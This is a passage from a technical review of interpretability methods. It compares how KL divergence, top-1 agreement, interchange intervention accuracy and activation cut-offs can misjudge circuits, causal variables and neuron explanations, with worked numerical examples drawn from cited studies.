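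This happens with the real circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. Miller and colleagues divided first and got substantially higher percentages, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Prompts that named the two people in one order also scored consistently higher than prompts that used the other order. So the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

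KL avoids both problems because it has no signs to cancel and no small denominator. But an average KL doesn't show how the error is spread across prompts. The same 0.14 nats could come from a slight mismatch on every prompt or from complete failure on a few. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average, which is good advice for any of these scores.

### When KL and top-1 agreement disagree about a circuit

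In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL, which avoids cancellation, picks the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of the same size, so that neither had the advantage of extra components. They calculated each circuit's KL on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often its top answer matched the full model's, including when the full model was wrong. For one task, completing a range of years, they instead checked whether the predicted year came after the starting year. They counted a misranking when the circuit with the better KL score did worse on this second test.

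The circuits came from four discovery methods, each run 30 times per task with different prompts. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for four of the tasks, three in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model. The table gives the results for these four tasks when resampling supplied the signals from outside the circuit.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Pairs misranked by KL | Average loss when misranked (points) |
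|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | one gradient estimates each effect | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | averaged gradients estimate each effect | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | patches and prunes connections in turn | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | trains a mask over all connections | 13.2% | 1.96 |

Other continuous scores misranked pairs at similar rates on these tasks. Over the same pairs from all four methods, KL misranked 18.0%, logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers 17.6%. On ten further tasks, which used small models built to contain a known circuit, KL misranked 8.7%, logit difference 21.7%, and probability difference 7.4%.

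Geng and colleagues also found misranking when they used no discovery method. They replaced some components of the known circuits with components from outside those circuits, keeping the size constant. KL misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of these edited circuits, depending on the task.

Geng and colleagues conclude that KL can favour the wrong circuit. They argue that an explanation of a model should at least reproduce the model's answers, and that their agreement test does detect damage to a circuit. The published circuit for the John and Mary task agreed with GPT-2 on 99% of test cases, but on an average of 48% after they replaced three-quarters of its connections.

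But the yardstick is top-1 agreement for nearly every task, and a threshold summary can itself misjudge a circuit. Consider two prompts with two possible answers each:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Top-1 agreement | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.01 | | |
| Circuit A | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.49 | 100% | 1.09 |
| Circuit B | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.01 | 50% | 0.0004 |

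Circuit B copies the model almost perfectly. Circuit A reverses the model's confidence, so it is certain where the model is unsure and vice versa. Under the study's rule, KL ranks this pair wrongly, but few people would choose A as the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree in this way and ask whether the difference matters in practice.

The misranking matters little for most of the misranked pairs in the first table. The median loss in agreement was 0.67 percentage points. Each of the 100 prompts was tested with three different sources of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, that loss is two answers out of 300. The loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. KL and agreement were also measured on different prompts, so chance alone could reverse the order of two nearly equal circuits. Among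 the edited circuits for the same four tasks, the loss was at least 5 points in 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs. Those 333 are harder to explain by a few near-ties between the full model's top answers. Measuring agreement only on prompts where the full model has a wide margin between its top answers would help show how many of them reflect real failures.

The models with known circuits provide a check that depends less on which measure is used as the standard. Under resampling, KL and agreement ranked the known circuit and an edited one in opposite orders in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and none of these involved a loss of 5 points. KL therefore rarely led to a seriously worse choice in these comparisons.

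All three continuous scores made the same mistake in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the four hand-studied tasks, counting all three kinds of replacement. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is not specific to KL. But it does not decide between the two interpretations either, since a threshold standard could disagree with all three scores because they are continuous. Logit and probability difference also reward the correct answer, while agreement gives credit for copying the model's mistakes. On a Python documentation completion task, where even the published circuit matched the model's answer only 34% of the time, probability difference misranked 53% of the edited pairs and KL misranked 5.6%.

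Misranking rates are much higher when the signals outside the circuit are replaced with zeros. For the discovered circuits on the four hand-studied tasks, KL's rate rose from 18.0% under resampling to 41.2% with zeros. But the agreement test always used resampling, so both the metric and the replacement differ in this comparison. A circuit that works under one kind of replacement may be incomplete under another, as the compiled transformer showed. The 41.2% is good evidence against choosing circuits with zeros and then relying on them under resampling, but much weaker evidence about KL.

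### Restoring signals from the full model

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals themselves cause misranking. A circuit's components still take input from outside it, and two circuits may respond differently when that input is unnatural. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point, all misranked by KL on both sets of prompts. They then put some of the full model's signals back into connections outside the circuits and checked whether KL now ranked each pair in the same order as agreement had.

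For each pair, they tried ten random selections of connections at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A selection counted only if it corrected the order on both the prompts used for the search and the held-out prompts. They found at least one such selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. At the 5% level, they succeeded for 60 pairs, typically by restoring 17 connections into a single component.

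The experiment shows that KL's ranking of two fixed circuits can depend on the signals they receive from outside. The ranking changed while the circuits and the formula stayed the same, so the formula alone can't explain the change. The check on held-out prompts makes it unlikely that the selections merely fitted the prompts used to find them.

The experiment doesn't show how often the replaced signals cause misranking in general. Geng and colleagues allowed the search up to 50 attempts per pair and ran no matched random controls. If two circuits have nearly equal KL, many small disturbances might reverse their order. They also didn't test how often the same search would turn a correctly ranked pair into a misranked one. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuits could not compute themselves. The experiment doesn't show that agreement is the better yardstick either, because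 Geng and colleagues assumed from the start that the ranking by agreement was correct.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A circuit identifies which parts of a model matter, and a causal explanation also specifies what they compute, by matching some internal part of the network to a variable in a proposed algorithm. In MIB's addition example, the hypothesis is that a model adding 17 and 25 stores somewhere whether to carry a 1. To test a proposed location, the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but swaps in the contents of that location from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

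Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If $q_i$ is the model's output after swap $i$ and $y_i$ is the predicted answer, then for answers of one token

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\arg\max q_i = y_i]$$

This is the ordinary formula for accuracy, with the hypothesis's predictions used as the correct answers, so IIA is a top-1 measure. A swap that raises the probability of 32 from 0.01 to 0.45 counts as a complete failure if 42 still has 0.50, while one that leaves 32 ahead by 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete success.

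The search for a location usually uses the probabilities. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the network's activations that behave like the proposed variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes training it by minimising cross-entropy, which here is the average negative log-probability of the predicted answer. The final score, however, uses only the top answer.

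Mueller and colleagues use logit difference for every circuit in MIB, but IIA for most causal variables. A partial effect therefore counts toward a circuit's score but may not count toward a variable's, so a circuit score of 0.9 is not comparable with a variable score of 90%. The exception is the John and Mary task, where the hypothesis itself predicts a logit difference, so MIB scores variables by the squared error between the predicted and actual values. MIB also drops every case in which the model answers one of the original prompts wrongly, so its IIA applies only to prompts the model answers correctly.

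An average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide a pattern of failures, just as an average logit difference can. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to decide whether a logical formula of the form "(A and B) or C" is true. The hypothesis that one location in the network stored the formula's final value had an IIA of about 0.78. One possible explanation was that the location stored the value unreliably.

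To find out, they checked individual pairs of inputs and grouped together those whose activations could be swapped in both directions with the predicted result. The inputs fell into two groups. In the first, "A and B" was false, so the formula's value was the value of C. In the second, "A and B" was true, so the formula was true whatever C was. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, but swaps between the groups often failed.

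The location behaved as if it stored only C. For example, the formula is true for an input where "A and B" is true and C is false. Swapping that input's C into an input where "A and B" is false makes the model answer "false", although the hypothesis predicts "true". Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and found a location that matched it almost perfectly. The average had hidden the problem, but they diagnosed it from yes-or-no results, without using probabilities.

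### What a perfect score proves

Even an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% doesn't prove that the network uses the proposed variable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how swapping activations along a single direction can change the answer as predicted, even when the component containing that direction normally plays no part in the task.

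Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The second can affect the answer, but it is zero on both prompts.

| | First coordinate (unread) | Second coordinate (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 |
| B after patching the whole component from A | 4 | 0 |
| B after patching only the diagonal from A | 2 | 2 |

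Patching the whole component has no effect on the answer, since the second coordinate stays at zero. Now suppose an optimiser chooses the diagonal direction, halfway between the two coordinates, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of A and B on it are $4/\sqrt{2}$ and 0, so the patch adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2,2)$$

to B's activation. The second coordinate is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the answer may change. The patch has used a difference in the unread coordinate to switch on a pathway that was inactive.

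Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found similar directions for factual recall. The same mechanism could explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

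Another way to describe the example is that the component contains two directions that both carry the variable, and the patch separates their effects, which normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but consider it implausible as a general account. They expect to find a direction of this kind in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange the relevant information, and it would be odd for all those layers to contain perfectly cancelling pairs.

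A distributional measure would not remove the illusion, because the patch does change the output, and KL and logit difference would also register an effect. The problem is that the method uses the effect of an artificial activation to infer what the network does with natural ones. Patching the whole component as well, as in the third row of the table, exposes the discrepancy. Makelov and colleagues also show that the method can succeed. They found a direction in the residual stream for the order of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

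Sutter and colleagues identified a more general problem. DAS rotates an activation into new coordinates before a swap and rotates the result back afterwards. A rotation is linear, but the definition of a causal explanation doesn't require linearity. They proved that allowing any reversible map makes it possible to match any algorithm that solves the task to any network that solves it, with perfect IIA. The proof mainly assumes that each layer retains all the information about the input, that for every possible answer each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

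The result is less surprising than it sounds because, if an activation identifies the input completely, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the right answer itself. It can then arrange the new coordinates so that, after any swap, the reverse map produces an activation that leads to that answer. The explanation therefore attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

The proof only shows that such a map exists, and a map built this way might fail on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps and tested them on held-out data. On a version of the John and Mary task, a flexible non-linear map reached 100% IIA on untrained Pythia language models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of inputs and had to judge whether the inputs were equal in both pairs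 or unequal in both. With linear maps, IIA dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were.

Part of this is a weakness of the metric. An IIA of 100% doesn't show whether the predicted name led by a wide or narrow margin, which would be useful to know about a random network. Reporting the probabilities would show the margin. But the maps were already trained by minimising a continuous loss, so they could still do the computation themselves if the final score were continuous too.

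Restricting the map to linear functions helps. With linear maps, IIA on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model became nearly perfect only by the end of training, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Running the same search on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control, because a high score there can't come from anything the network has learned. However, a linear search may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form.

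On MIB's addition task, the best linear map for the carried 1 reached an IIA of 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried 1, or may store it non-linearly. A more flexible map might well raise the score, but the higher score would be weaker evidence that the model carries the 1.

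## Turning activations into on and off

Researchers who study a model's internals also choose between counting categories and keeping the numbers. A neuron produces a number for every input, but many studies record only whether it "fired", meaning whether that number passed a cut-off. The choice of cut-off can change what the neuron appears to respond to.

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. ReLU, a common one, turns every negative sum into zero, so "firing" can mean any output above zero. Some other functions can output negative values, which makes zero a less obvious threshold.

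Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token, then approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. One common type keeps the $k$ largest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

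Suppose a neuron's values on eight inputs are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 3 and 5. It fires on five inputs if any positive value counts as firing, on two if only the top quarter counts, and on one if only the strongest counts. If the three weak inputs have nothing in common with the two strong ones, a researcher may describe the neuron differently under each choice.

### What a cut-off costs

Statisticians have studied this loss for decades, mostly in psychology and medicine. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* summarises two of the best-known results. Cohen (1983) showed that splitting a normally distributed variable at its mean weakens its correlation with other variables, and that cuts further from the mean weaken it more. MacCallum and colleagues (2002) showed that splitting also makes a measurement less reliable, because it treats everyone on the same side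 of the cut as identical.

For two jointly normal variables, the size of the loss has an exact formula. If a share $s$ of cases lies above the cut-off $c$, measured in standard deviations from the mean, splitting one variable multiplies the correlation by

$$\frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

where $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $c$. At the median this is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. A correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40, and the share of variance explained falls from 25% to 16%, which is 64% of what it was. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender in health research, gives an equivalent figure: a median split costs as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data.

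| Share of cases above the cut-off | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.21 | 4% |

Activations are rarely normally distributed, so these figures don't apply to them directly. A sparse feature is zero most of the time, and the loss depends mainly on how much its non-zero values vary relative to their mean. Suppose a feature is zero on 99% of tokens. If the standard deviation of its non-zero values is a fifth of their mean, recording only on or off keeps about 96% of the feature's variance. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it keeps about half.

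Cut-offs are easier to defend where real groups exist. *Differences between left- and right-handers in approach/avoidance motivation* describes simulations in which continuous variables did better than split ones in most but not all cases. It contrasts splitting people at the median strength of hand preference, which is artificial, with splitting them into left- and right-handers, who may be two real groups.

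A cut-off can also help if part of the scale is mostly noise. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* is about a score for how well patients respond to lithium. When simulated scores were much more reliable at one end of the scale, splitting them at 3 kept more statistical power than using the full score or splitting at the median of 5. When reliability was the same at both ends, the full score did better. So on-or-off summaries of a neuron may be reasonable if its low values are noise, but that needs testing.

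### Two cut-offs in Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for units in image networks that detect concepts such as lamps or bicycle wheels. Each unit produces a map of activations, one for each region of the picture. The researchers compared these maps with a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, often pixel by pixel.

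The first cut-off defines firing. For each unit, Bau and colleagues chose the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, over all positions in all images. This gives a set $M$ of active pixels, which they compared with the set $L$ of pixels labelled with a concept, using intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Under the second cut-off, a unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Suppose a unit is active on 500 pixels, lamps cover 300, and the two overlap on 100. The IoU is 100/700, or about 0.14, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although it is inactive on two-thirds of the lamp pixels and 80% of its active pixels are outside the lamps.

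*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that 0.04 is very low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain the choice. Even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and in the network they rate most interpretable, only a small fraction of units pass. The scores are low partly because of the first cut-off. If a unit can be active on only 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every active pixel falls on the concept.

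Bau and colleagues report that changing the second cut-off changes the number of detectors, but the ranking of the networks stays stable. Their comparisons are therefore more reliable than their counts of detectors. In one comparison, they rotated a layer's activations so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the layer's information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that individual units in that network are more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of them, but much weaker evidence that any particular unit "is" a lamp detector.

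### Below the strongest activations

Bau and colleagues report stability under changes to the IoU cut-off. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) varied the range of activations that counts as firing, and the explanations changed with it. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best description of each range separately. A description could combine up to three concepts, as in "Black OR Blue OR Sky".

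The table gives their results for the last layer of ResNet18, an image network. A "default" description is one the search also tends to produce for an untrained network, so it reveals nothing the network has learned.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Share of neurons with a default description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

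The lowest activation range has the highest IoU and the least informative descriptions. Weak activations cover large parts of most pictures, and so do broad labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", so the two overlap heavily whatever the neuron responds to. IoU scores from different cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

The middle ranges are more informative. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises, so its strongest activations show a narrower version of the same concept. Another neuron responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, and the top range alone would not show all three.

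Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts in their highest activation range. La Rosa and colleagues later put the figure at about 85% when they considered all five ranges. Some of that increase follows from the definition, because five descriptions have more chances to be unrelated than one, and La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective. Still, the 31% figure covers only the highest range, so it doesn't describe everything those neurons do.

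The high cut-off treats weaker activations as off, but the network uses them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked different ranges of activations and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Masking lower ranges changed them about as much as masking the highest. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so this doesn't mean that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one.

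### Judging a neuron by its top ten sentences

Another common method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

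In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing description of the neuron, but the description would have been different for each collection.

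Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Sets that most activated arbitrary mixtures of neurons also had patterns 82% of the time, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

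Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT represents sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning.

A top-ten list is also a relative cut-off, because a sentence that activates a neuron weakly can still make the list if its collection has nothing stronger. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top tens from pairs of collections, they found that in 62% of cases every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more than every sentence in the other.

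The whole range of activations can reveal patterns that don't appear in the top examples. Among the Quora questions, the word "quick" becomes steadily less common as the activation of neuron 275 rises. A list of top sentences would show only that "quick" is rare there, as most words are in most lists. But these trends can also be specific to one collection, so they need the same check on other texts.

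### Testing the scores for explanations

A researcher who has a description of a neuron needs a score for how well the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such scores. Each one checks a neuron's activations on a set of inputs against labels showing which inputs contain the described concept.

Their introductory example is a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. They define recall as the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, and precision as the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Some papers swap the two names. The description "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, while "dog" has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Only "pet" has both, which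 gives it a perfect IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, both of which start from the correct labels for a neuron:

- The missing labels test removes half the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on real neurons in image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

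Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 100,000 inputs and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

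Recall doesn't penalise overly broad descriptions, and precision doesn't penalise overly narrow ones. Accuracy barely changes in either test because nearly all the inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, and both sets of wrong labels are still correct on those inputs. If the concept occurred in a fifth of the inputs, accuracy would fall by 10 or 20 points. Rare concepts are the main reason scores fail, which matters especially for sparse autoencoder features because most are rarely active.

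Of the five scores that passed, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve binarise the neuron's activations, usually by counting some top percentage as on, while correlation and cosine similarity use the full values. The failing scores also include both kinds, so using the full values doesn't guarantee that a score will pass. Recall, precision and accuracy binarise activations, while the mean activation difference uses the full values. It subtracts the neuron's average activation on inputs without the concept from its average on inputs with it. If the neuron in the example has a value of 1 whenever it is active, removing half the labels leaves the average on labelled inputs at 1 and raises the average on unlabelled inputs from 0 to only 0.0005, so the score barely changes.

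The choice of inputs can matter as much as the formula. Some well-known studies of language models calculate the correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are among those that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons with random sampling alone, but for only 60% with the mixed sample. A small sample dominated by top examples contains few of the inputs that would show that a description is too broad.

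Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU, which always give the same ranking, and 0.67 for recall. The researchers suggest that binarising discards useful information and that no single cut-off suits every neuron. But neurons inside a network may behave differently from output neurons, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests.

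Cut-offs cause similar problems for attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) compared such maps with human annotations in several formats, including outlines, boxes and points. They scored the maps with their full values and again after a cut-off. The cut-off changed which format matched best for one of the four attribution methods on each of two datasets, for two methods on a third dataset and for three on a set of lung scans. On the lung scans, the rankings of methods and formats with and without the cut-off had a slight negative correlation (−0.17).

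### Replacing the cut-off with smooth weights

A May 2026 proposal avoids a hard cut-off when choosing images to illustrate a feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, and a feature's activation on each image, $s(x)$. The usual method keeps only the images whose activation is above some value. Theirs keeps every image but gives more weight to those with higher activations:

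$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour high activations, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their theorem compares the two methods when both produce the same average activation. The smoothly weighted distribution is then at least as close in KL to the natural distribution as the one left by a hard cut-off, and they are equally close only if the two are identical. This is because, of all distributions with that average activation, the smooth one has the smallest KL from itself to the natural distribution.

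Here is an invented example in which images have an activation of 0, 1 or 2:

| | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Average activation | KL to natural (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 | |
| Only images above 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.30 |
| Smooth weights | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 1.46 |

The smooth version is closer to natural images and contains more of the strongest examples, whereas four-fifths of the images that pass the cut-off activate the feature only weakly. But 29% of the smooth version consists of images that don't activate the feature at all. Zhou and colleagues treat closeness to natural images as a measure of interpretability, but this example suggests that a version can be closer to natural images without being easier to interpret. A person trying to work out what the feature detects might well prefer the second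 row.

Their second argument is that hard cut-offs are unstable. Raising a cut-off slightly gives some images a probability of zero, so KL from the old distribution to the new one is infinite, however few images were lost. Total variation gives a more moderate result. In a two-dimensional simulation, a small increase in the target activation changed the hard version 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the smooth one. The smooth method still requires a researcher to choose $\beta$ instead of a cut-off, but a small change in $\beta$ has only a small effect.

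A comparison from the interpretability company Goodfire shows how much the position of a cut-off can matter. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner studied 20 small networks whose weights other methods had already split into simple parts. The task was to group parts that belong to the same mechanism by finding which ones tend to be important on the same inputs. Mayner scored each grouping against known labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

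| How importance was recorded | Score for grouping | Score for separating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full values | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| On if above 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| On if above 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

The higher cut-off lost almost none of the grouping score, while the lower one lost nearly a quarter. The lower cut-off may have done worse because it counts very small values as on. A part with an importance of 0.02 on every input would appear to work together with every other part at a cut-off of 0.01, but would never count as on at 0.1. The last column shows how well each method distinguishes pairs of parts in the same mechanism from other pairs before any grouping, and the methods differ little on this measure. The results also varied between networks, and the confidence intervals for both cut-offs' disadvantage in grouping extend to zero. Mayner designed the experiment mainly to test a different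 grouping method, so it is an illustration rather than a thorough study of cut-offs.

### When on or off is enough

Several recent studies found that binarising sparse features lowers performance only slightly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used features from Google's Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They added up each feature's activations over a text and counted the feature as on if the total was above 1. A simple classifier trained on these on-or-off values did about as well as the best alternative, which used the full values of the strongest features at each token. But binarising after selecting those strongest features could make the results worse. The selection has already removed most weak activations, so the remaining values may contain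 much of the useful information.

*Less is Enough* (2026) used features to measure the variety in a set of synthetic training texts. Its standard measure counts the relevant features that at least one text activates. Weighting the features by how often they were active gave slightly worse models after training, and weighting them by how strongly they were active gave slightly better ones. For this purpose, then, it mattered mainly which features were present.

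Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) ran the most extensive test in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, training small networks on 121 tabular tasks. Each network expanded its input into a layer up to 256 times as wide and kept at most the top 10% of units. On the 73 classification tasks, setting the kept units to 1 lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points at every width. Binarising an ordinary ReLU layer, where many more units can be active, lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points in the widest layers and by little in narrower ones.

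On the 48 tasks that required predicting a number, binarising the activations always reduced the share of variance explained, by 0.010 to 0.038 for the sparse layers and by 0.015 to 0.068 for the ordinary ones. Part of the contrast with the classification tasks may come from the scoring, since accuracy changes only if the top class does, while any error in a predicted number affects the variance explained.

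Asghari and colleagues also trained their networks with binary units from the start, so the networks could adapt to them. Binarising the neurons of a finished model is different because the model may have learned to store information in the exact activation values.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) investigated where that information goes when a method rules out intermediate values. Ordinary features are often interpretable only when strongly active. In the top 70% of its activation range, one feature in a small language model was active inside the documentation of Python code, but below that it was active in all kinds of text. Quirke and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders (a related type of network) whose features can only be 0 or 1.

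Quirke and colleagues measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature, then testing how well a model could use the description to predict where the feature was active. Binary features scored higher on average than ordinary ones. However, the binary versions reproduced the original activations less accurately, and some of their features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No ordinary feature in the comparison was active on more than a tenth of tokens. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, the binary versions often scored lower than the ordinary ones.

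They suspect that the information from the weak activations had moved into these very frequent features, and they don't recommend binary versions for most purposes. But in a single run on a larger model, binary features scored higher even with the weighting (0.80 against 0.66), and *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different design, found no significant increase in reconstruction error compared with ordinary autoencoders.

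The most direct way to test whether a model needs exact activation values is to remove them and measure how well it still performs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes this kind of test for small language models in which most weights are zero. The test replaces each activation in a circuit with one of two values, depending on whether it is above or below a cut-off, and measures the loss on the task.

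Some parts of these circuits were understandable but didn't seem suited to two values. One, in a circuit that counts brackets, took one value outside any list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. Any single cut-off would merge two of these. The values of other parts increased steadily through the text, so no fixed number of levels would describe them. This increase helped the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

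## Whether the answer changes, as a test of explanations

Explanations of a model's answer can also be highlighted words, a sentence of justification, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers often test these by changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. In such tests, an explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the answer.

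A decision-flip test records only whether an intervention changes the model's top answer. The continuous version measures the total variation distance between the model's distributions over the possible answers before and after the intervention.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s had an attention layer that gave each word a weight. The weights added up to 1, and the model based its answer on the weighted average of the words' internal representations. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reason for the answer.

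Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by changing only the model's attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median total variation between the old and new outputs. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept total variation within 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability of the review being positive both times. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

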